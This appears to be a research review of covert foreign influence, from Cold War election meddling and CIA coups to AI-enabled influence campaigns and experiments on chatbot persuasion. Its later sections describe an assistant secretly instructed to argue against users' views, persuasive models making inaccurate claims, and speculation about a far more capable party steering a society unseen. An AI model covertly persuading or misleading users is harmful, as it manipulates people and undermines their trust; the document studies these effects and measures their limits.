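None of the shifts in the table would have changed the result in 1964, 1972 or 1984, when the loser trailed by 18 points or more. When several parties compete, some of the extra votes come from minor parties rather than the main rival, so a given shift can overturn only a smaller margin.

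Levin also applies the estimates to elections where a power did intervene. In West Germany in 1972, Willy Brandt's Social Democrats won 230 seats to the Christian Democrats' 225. Levin calculates that without covert Soviet help, they would have lost by 216 to 236. In India in 1977, similar help saved Indira Gandhi's Congress party about 11 seats, but it still lost more than 150. These calculations subtract the estimated average effect from the real result, so they can't confirm the estimate.

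Levin's estimates suggest that open interventions work better than secret ones, contrary to the usual case for covert influence, but the data don't firmly establish this. The range of error for the covert effect runs from slightly below zero to about 5 points and overlaps heavily with the range for open interventions. When Levin compared only elections with similar conditions, the covert effect rose to about 3 points and was clearly above zero. Governments also choose secrecy mainly where they expect open help to backfire, so the two methods face different electorates. Levin explains the advantage of open interventions by arguing that a great power can openly promise or threaten more than any local politician can, while secret help has to stay small enough to deny.

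A larger doubt concerns who gets help. Levin argues that great powers avoid hopeless candidates, while likely winners refuse foreign aid because it comes with obligations. Most interventions should therefore occur in close races, where a few points matter. But the ten parties that received both open and secret help did about 10 points worse than the model predicted. Levin suspects that they were already in deep trouble, as Yeltsin was in 1996 with 8 per cent in early polls. If weaknesses the model misses can outweigh the effect of foreign help, strengths it misses could make that effect look larger than it is. According to a book note from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, it is extremely difficult to separate the effect of meddling from everything else that influences votes.

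### Overthrowing governments in secret

Governments can also try to remove a foreign leader without waiting for an election. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke used archives to list every American attempt to do so during the Cold War. The covert methods included assassination, sponsoring coups, and arming or funding dissidents. Of 70 attempts between 1947 and 1989, 64 were covert and 6 overt, according to the review *Rule by Secrecy* (2026). Many of the covert operations were violent.

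The covert attempts usually failed. According to a passage from O'Rourke's book quoted in The Austrian, 39 of the 64 did not replace their targets, so 25, or 39 per cent, succeeded. SoBrief's summary of the book, *Covert Regime Change*, gives a success rate of 66 per cent for overt attempts, but that is only four cases out of six. If overt and covert attempts were equally likely to succeed, chance alone would produce at least four successes in six about one time in five. Covert operations tended to succeed against weak states that mattered little to the wider contest with the Soviet Union.

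In June 1954 a few hundred exiles armed by the CIA crossed into Guatemala, while a CIA radio station that pretended to broadcast from inside the country reported a large rebellion. President Jacobo Árbenz resigned within ten days, although the exiles had not beaten the army. Its officers refused to fight for him, largely because they guessed that the United States was behind the exiles and feared that American troops would follow. The operation therefore depended on hiding the American role from the public but not from the officers.

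Replacing a leader also didn't reliably give Washington what it wanted. O'Rourke says Washington aimed to install people with similar policies but found this difficult, and that exposed failures made bad relations worse. *Rule by Secrecy* lists political collapse, mass violence and long-term instability among the consequences. Guatemala had a civil war from 1960 to 1996 that killed about 200,000 people. We can't blame the CIA for all such violence on these figures alone, because it often intervened in countries that were already unstable. But a sponsor who wants a society intact, as the admiral wants the port's trade, would have to count this risk against intervening.

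### What the sponsors gained

In *Commercial Imperialism?*, Berger, Easterly and colleagues (2013) asked whether countries bought more American goods when the CIA had installed their leader or was secretly helping to keep that leader in power. They chose purchases because these are easier to measure than friendly policies. Their sample covers 166 countries from 1947 to 1989, 51 of which had such a leader at some point. They classified each country year by year, so Chile counts as under American influence from 1964 to 1970, when the CIA-backed Eduardo Frei was president, and from 1973 to 1988, under Augusto Pinochet, but not under Salvador Allende in between.

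In the years of influence, these countries bought a larger share of their imports from the United States. Their total imports didn't rise, so American goods were replacing goods from elsewhere, and they sold no more to the United States than before. Berger and colleagues tested several innocent explanations:

- Cheaper trade between the two countries should have favoured goods that American firms made relatively well. The increase was largest in goods they made relatively badly.
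- Leaders who simply liked the West should have bought more from other Western countries too, and they didn't.
- American aid and loans did increase, but could account for at most 16 per cent of the effect.

The effect was close to zero where the government made up a small share of the economy, and it grew with that share. This suggests the governments themselves were buying the goods. A citizen who saw a ministry's new American trucks would have had no obvious way to tell whether the purchase was political.

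The study shows that a secret sponsor can gain materially from a cooperative leader, but not how often a sponsor gets one, because Berger and colleagues included only successful interventions. They also had to decide which interventions were the CIA's work, and historians still dispute how much the agency contributed to Pinochet's coup in 1973.

### Why so many attempts fail

The people a sponsor relies on have their own aims. A US Senate inquiry in 1975 found that the CIA had secretly paid more than half the cost of Eduardo Frei's 1964 campaign in Chile. In 1970, when Washington wanted Frei's help to stop Salvador Allende from taking office, Frei refused to interfere with the constitutional process. A leader with strong support at home can refuse a sponsor, and one who obeys for lack of that support may struggle to stay in power.

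Levin told E-International Relations that great powers also usually understand another country's politics too poorly to interfere successfully without guidance from local politicians. If no significant local politician will cooperate, they don't try. In Venezuela in 1958, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly funding one side, but it stayed out because the other main candidate expected to win and turned down its offer of help. The great powers also usually couldn't create a serious party of their own. At most they persuaded existing parties to unite behind a candidate.

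Trying to keep an operation secret can make it fail. In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Newspapers had already reported the training camps, but President Kennedy still cancelled a second air strike to make American involvement easier to deny. Castro's forces defeated the exiles in three days.

Leaks can also come from the sponsor's own side. Berger and colleagues describe research by Dube, Kaplan and Naidu on American companies that had connections to the CIA and stood to gain from planned coups. The companies' share prices rose just after officials authorised the coups, which suggests that somebody had told investors about the plans. War on the Rocks (2019) quotes O'Rourke's finding that most covert operations did not stay covert and that many "sparked blowback in unanticipated ways".

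The harm from exposure varies, however. The Thai party that took American money in 1969 warned that a leak would destroy it. But when Corstange and Marinov tested reactions to open foreign support in Lebanon, supporters of the favoured side thought better of the foreign power, while that side's opponents thought worse of it.

### The cases nobody has found

Every covert operation in these studies eventually came to light, so the studies can't show how many never did. A failed coup leaves trials, bodies and memoirs, while a sponsor who quietly helps a minister who was a plausible choice anyway may leave only a few payments to find. The public record therefore probably overrepresents failures. It probably also overrepresents operations by governments that open their files.

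Undiscovered operations could change O'Rourke's success rate a good deal. If historians have found all 39 failures but only half the successes, the true count would be 50 successes in 89 attempts, or 56 per cent instead of 39. The true rate might also be lower, because some attempts fail too early to leave much trace, as when an officer declines a bribe and tells nobody. If historians have found every success but only half the failures, the rate would be 24 per cent. SoBrief notes that even a target that discovers an operation may keep quiet to avoid looking weak or provoking the sponsor.

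Levin did more than most to account for cases that stayed secret. He stopped his first count at 2000 so that secrets had time to emerge, and he used sources that the interfering governments couldn't censor, such as Mitrokhin's notes. Few of his covert cases became public before the vote, and leaving those out barely changed the results. In *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (2025), he extended the count to 2014 and searched again for cases missed in the earlier period. The period covered grew by 25.5 per cent and the number of cases by 37.4 per cent, to about 160, so either interference became more frequent after 2000 or the first search had missed some cases.

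If Levin missed an intervention, he counted that election as free of interference. Missed interventions would hardly affect his average unless they were very numerous or worked much better than the ones he found. People who worry about unusually skilful interference have these missed cases in mind, and a larger sample of ordinary interventions wouldn't show whether that worry is justified.

### Campaigns that used AI

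In October 2026 OpenAI described a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign that had used ChatGPT in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, and banned the accounts behind them. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian operators ran a supposedly independent research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its local employees apparently "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation", and much of what the centre published was their own honest research. The operators also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents, and some of the resulting claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

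NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes the widest-reaching episode. The operators said they had impersonated an education authority and persuaded some schools in Peru to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring Bandera's admirers from entry.

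The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 AI-written articles in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Its social media comments, also written with AI, attracted few likes or replies.

OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a message travels, for example from one platform to many, or into established media. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that these two campaigns scored 4 and 5. Of three other campaigns that OpenAI has rated, a Chinese one also scored 4 and the other two scored lower:

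| Campaign | Main method | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Russian, Latin America | Front research centre, forgeries, impersonated officials | 5 |
| Iranian | Articles by invented journalists | 4 |
| Chinese, Latin America | Long articles placed in newspapers, perhaps for payment | 4 |
| Russian, "International Burke Institute" | Fake institute, mostly promoted on social media | Low 3 |
| Mass commenting | Large numbers of social media comments | 2 |

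The pattern arises partly because stories that reach established media score higher on the scale. But OpenAI also judged that the stories in established outlets had reached more people than those spread through fake accounts. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the fake institute listed real experts who had never heard of it, yet most of its posts got few views. In 2024 OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo said in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* that AI helped operators write and translate more, but didn't solve their main problem of getting material in front of people in a credible way.

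A campaign can get a 5 on the Breakout Scale because a politician repeated a story that most people ignored or disbelieved, so the rating doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind. Levin's 3 points, by contrast, are an estimate of votes. Even reach is hard to measure. OpenAI first rated another Russian operation 3 because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites, but later learned that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators in Latin America also took credit, in reports to their superiors, for events they hadn't caused.

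They wrote many of those reports with ChatGPT, which helped OpenAI catch them. More careful operators might avoid commercial AI services or run an open model on their own computers, where OpenAI would never see them, so this record also over-represents careless ones. According to the record, the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with some of the work made easier. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, thinks AI did more than that for the Iranians, who would have struggled a few years ago to write articles that real editors would publish.

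### What greater capability would change

Poor local knowledge is the limit that a far more capable party could most easily overcome. If it could read everything a society published and overhear much of the rest, it wouldn't need a local politician to explain the voters, but it would still need a candidate for them to vote for. A clerk on the port's council can be useful to the admiral even if the admiral already knows how every member will vote, because only the clerk can put an item on the agenda.

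Exposure would probably become rarer too. Many of the best sources on covert operations are people who changed sides, wrote memoirs or testified, and a sponsor that used machines for most of the work would employ fewer people who could do so. But some methods can't work without some exposure. A promise of aid can't sway voters who don't know about it, and if a local candidate makes the promise instead of the sponsor, the candidate gets the credit and becomes harder to control.

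Better judgement of character would help a sponsor choose intermediaries who shared its aims, but the intermediaries' aims could still change once they held office and had supporters to satisfy. The sponsor could watch them more closely and threaten to withdraw its help, but an intermediary who no longer needed the help could ignore the threat, as Frei did.

The backlash after exposure might get worse as the gap in capability widened. People who discover that a neighbouring state has paid for a newspaper can investigate, pass a law and move on. If they discovered that a much more capable civilisation had done it, they might doubt every newspaper and election result, including honest ones. That distrust could make the society harder to influence, or too divided to resist.

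We can only guess how much a larger gap in capability would increase the size of the effect. The United States and the Soviet Union were far richer than most of their targets, but their officials did not understand politics much better than the people they were trying to influence. A CIA officer in Santiago in 1964 knew some secrets that Chileans didn't, but knew much less than they did about Chile. Levin found no clear improvement when powers intervened again in the same country, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a gain or loss of several points. A second attempt by the same embassy is also a very small step up in capability. An intervener that could move the vote by 12 points instead of 3 would have reversed all 14 of the American elections, but none in Levin's data had that kind of advantage over the voters.

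## Experiments on steering the choices of groups and people

In an experiment, researchers can add an outside influence to some groups, leave it out of others and compare the results. Historians can't make that comparison for Chile's 1964 election, because they can't rerun it without the CIA's money. Experiments therefore give much better evidence about causes, but only for choices small enough to study in a laboratory or a survey.

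### Robots among cockroaches

The closest laboratory parallel to a capable party acting unrecognised inside a weaker group is an experiment that placed robots among cockroaches. In *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices*, Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007) put groups of 16 into a round arena one metre across, with two plastic discs hung just above the floor as shelters. Some groups were all cockroaches, and others were 12 cockroaches and 4 small robots. Cockroaches recognise each other mainly by touch and smell, so the researchers wrapped the robots in paper carrying the scent of male cockroaches, at the same strength as on a live insect.

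Cockroaches have no leader and don't compare shelters. Each one wanders at random and rests where it finds cover, staying longer if the spot is dark and longer still if others are there. In the researchers' model, the rate at which a cockroach leaves a shelter is

θ ÷ [1 + ρ((x + βr) ÷ S)ⁿ]

where x and r are the numbers of cockroaches and robots in the shelter, S is how many it can hold, and β is how much a robot counts compared with a cockroach. θ is the highest leaving rate, which is greater for a lighter shelter, and ρ and n set how much company matters. If n is 2 and company matters a lot, doubling the number present cuts the leaving rate to about a quarter. A small early lead therefore grows until most of the group is in one place.

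In the main test, one shelter was darker than the other. Without robots, the cockroaches settled on one shelter in 22 of 30 trials, and in 16 of those they chose the darker one. The researchers then added robots that followed the same rule but preferred the lighter shelter. The mixed groups chose the lighter shelter in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 27 per cent for cockroaches alone.

In the other 39 per cent of trials, the cockroaches drew the robots to the darker shelter. This could happen because the robots, like the cockroaches, stayed longer where there were others. Halloy and colleagues wanted machines that took part in the group's decision, and didn't test robots that refused to move.

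The robots were simple, and the capability lay with the researchers, who had worked out the scent and the resting rule and needed about 600 three-hour trials to develop the robots and run the experiments. The lighter shelter was still much darker than the open floor, and cockroaches sometimes chose it even without the robots. The robots only changed the odds between two acceptable places, which is much less than leading a group into danger.

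### How many people it takes to change a convention

People also tend to do what those around them do, and a minority that never gives way can exploit this. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon agreed on a name. The researchers then brought in confederates who pushed a different one.

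In five groups the confederates made up at most 21 per cent of the members, and all five attempts failed. On average only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name in the final round. In the other five groups the confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and a majority adopted the new name every time. In one pair of groups, the confederates who succeeded had only one more member than those who failed.

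The change is abrupt partly because a small increase in the share of people using the new name makes others much more likely to switch. Suppose people remember their last 12 meetings and use whichever name they heard more often. If 20 per cent of partners use the new name, the chance of hearing it in at least 7 of those meetings is about 0.4 per cent. If 25 per cent do, the chance is about 1.4 per cent. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else until they switch back. With too few confederates, people switch back faster than new ones join, but with slightly more, the new name spreads.

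Centola and colleagues stress that 25 per cent isn't a universal threshold. (It is a coincidence that the four robots among 16 were also a quarter of their group.) Their participants had no reason to care which name their group adopted, and people defending a religion or an income would presumably resist change more strongly. But the threshold rose only slightly when the researchers gave the simulated people in their model a bias towards the old convention.

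A foreign sponsor could hardly supply a quarter of a country's population. It could more easily supply three members of a 12-member committee, or a quarter of the accounts in an online forum, where one operator can pose as many people. A sponsor that fell just short of a quarter would achieve little for its money. The confederates in these experiments were no more capable than anyone else, and succeeded because there were enough of them and they did not give in.

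### What makes a chatbot persuasive

An AI chatbot can try to persuade people one at a time, without the support of a group. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that tried to persuade them of it. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

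Three of the strongest models moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points more than in the control group. When the researchers contacted people again a month after conversations with one model, GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of its effect remained. They also measured what made the models more persuasive:

| Change | Extra points of persuasion |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different final training | 3.5 |
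| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Arguments tailored to the person | 0.4 |

The small effect of tailoring is some evidence against the idea that a hidden persuader would win by knowing each victim intimately. Depending on the method, the models had people's starting opinions, their reasons for them, and up to nine details such as age and party. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results apply only to the kinds of tailoring that researchers have tried, and a far more capable party might understand people much better than a model can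 from nine details.

The models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with claims. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Stories and appeals to people's moral values were less persuasive, and some of those approaches worked worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

The extra claims were often less reliable. Across all the conversations, 81 per cent of claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 16 points on average, and by 26 points if they had started out opposed. They also estimated that nearly 30 per cent of the claims made using this combination would be inaccurate.

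The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told a model to invent information in one test, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The prosecutor in the courtroom example had to persuade without lying, and on this evidence lying would not have helped a chatbot much.

### Voters in real campaigns

Most of those 707 issues were not about to come to a vote. Lin and colleagues (2025) ran their trials before national elections, about which people usually have firmer views. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the American trial, in which 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024 and then talked with a chatbot that supported one of them. The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

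Three rounds of messages with a chatbot moved voters' support by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). About a third of the effect remained a month later. The chatbots changed the minds of opponents more than they strengthened existing support. Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris, and opposition supporters in similar Canadian and Polish trials moved by up to 10 points (The Star, 2025, *Studies*). In Massachusetts, the effect on opinions about legalising psychedelic drugs also reached double figures.

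These points measure how far people lean towards Harris, so they can't be compared with Levin's 3 points for foreign help, which were shares of the vote. A Trump supporter who moves from 5 to 9 on the scale still votes for Trump. An average shift of 3 points could therefore change many votes or almost none, depending on how many people were near the middle.

These models also made false claims, although the researchers had told them to stick to facts. In all three countries, the models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims. A sponsor who relied on such a model might spread errors that nobody intended.

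### AI against expert human persuaders

Whether AI is more persuasive than skilled people matters to the argument about contact. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that every model they tested changed views on immigration more than a human advocate did. But the advocate appeared in a video of 30 to 60 seconds, while the models held conversations, so the format may explain some of the difference.

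*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairer contest. Human and AI persuaders used the same chat interface, and participants weren't told which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat.

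| Persuader | Points of persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap between them and the AI but did not close it. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

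The AI wrote nearly 300 words almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Its lead apparently came from the number of claims it made, and it showed no sign of understanding people better than a good debater does. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

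Most of the effect wore off within five to ten months. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A sponsor who wanted to win a vote would therefore have to time the conversations carefully or keep repeating them, and these trials don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

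### From opinions to actions

In a further test, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with an AI. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. When the researchers offered people another £1 some months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

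Petitions gave similar results. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, counted people as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address on a real petition. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

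Instructions to give facts about the issue changed opinions most but were the least effective at getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An admiral who wants the shopkeepers to petition the council should therefore talk to those who already like the foreigners, and may not need to change anyone's mind.

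### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

In all these trials, researchers paid people to interact with a persuader, which a covert sponsor can rarely arrange. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant like the popular commercial ones and paid American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

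For the next eight weeks, one group had an assistant that was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant. At the end, one of those two had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

The researchers measured the change in *standard deviations*, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. One open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert method would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open one by about 21.

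After five weeks of waiting for openings, the assistant had brought up basic income with only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. This mild form of agenda-setting raised the share to 60 per cent by the end. The other 40 per cent never encountered the argument, and the admiral's newspaper would have the same trouble reaching readers who bought it only for the shipping prices.

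The rarity of the argument only partly explains the small effect. Among people who did meet the argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of about 0.07, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark during a chat about household bills is weaker than a sustained discussion. But an earlier test on the same platform suggests that a hidden slant can shift opinion when people are already discussing the subject. The researchers asked people to discuss social media with the assistant, which was secretly told to be either positive or balanced. The positive version shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later.

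People with the covert persuader were slightly more likely to say that the assistant seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. The covert method raised ratings of whether the assistant was trying to persuade them by 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 1.55 for the open conversation. The covert method was therefore about a twelfth as noticeable and about a tenth as effective. On these rough figures, secrecy gave little advantage, since the assistant attracted less suspicion mostly because it persuaded less.

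The researchers had kept the assistant restrained and hadn't trained it to persuade. A determined company could push harder, at a greater risk of discovery. But the researchers had chosen an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive ones. Since any persuasion has to appear in what the assistant writes, they suggest that outsiders could detect it by regularly asking the same questions and comparing the answers.

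### Rivals, officials and wider gaps

Each person in the conversation trials heard from only one persuader. In a real campaign the other side would answer, perhaps with an AI of its own. If effects simply added up, an AI that moved people 13 points one way and a debater who moved them 8 points the other way would produce a net shift of 5 points, and two equally persuasive AIs would cancel out. But they may not, because a reply could also expose false claims that nobody had questioned. If both sides rented the same AI, its developer could still indirectly influence the outcome by deciding which positions it would argue for, even if every user had equal access.

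The total effect of persuasion depends as much on how many people it reaches as on how strongly it moves each of them. If an open conversation shifts the vote by 21 points among people who have one, but only one voter in ten does, the total shifts by about 2 points. A sponsor who needs to influence only a few officials doesn't need wide reach. In the trials against human persuaders, 48 per cent of people who began by opposing a position supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various human persuaders. But these were volunteers with nothing to lose by changing their minds about one issue. A minister has advisers, a party and a career to protect, and can privately agree with an argument without acting on it.

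We also can't infer from the trials how persuasive a much more capable party would be. The 2025 estimate is that ten times the computing power adds 1.6 points, so doubling a 10-point effect through computing power alone would take about two million times as much. Better training has already produced faster gains, but theories of communication suggest that there is a limit to how far people can be persuaded. Both the estimate and the theories are based on persuaders that humans can roughly keep up with. The only experiment here with a gap as wide as the argument supposes is the cockroach experiment, which tested only the choice of a resting place.
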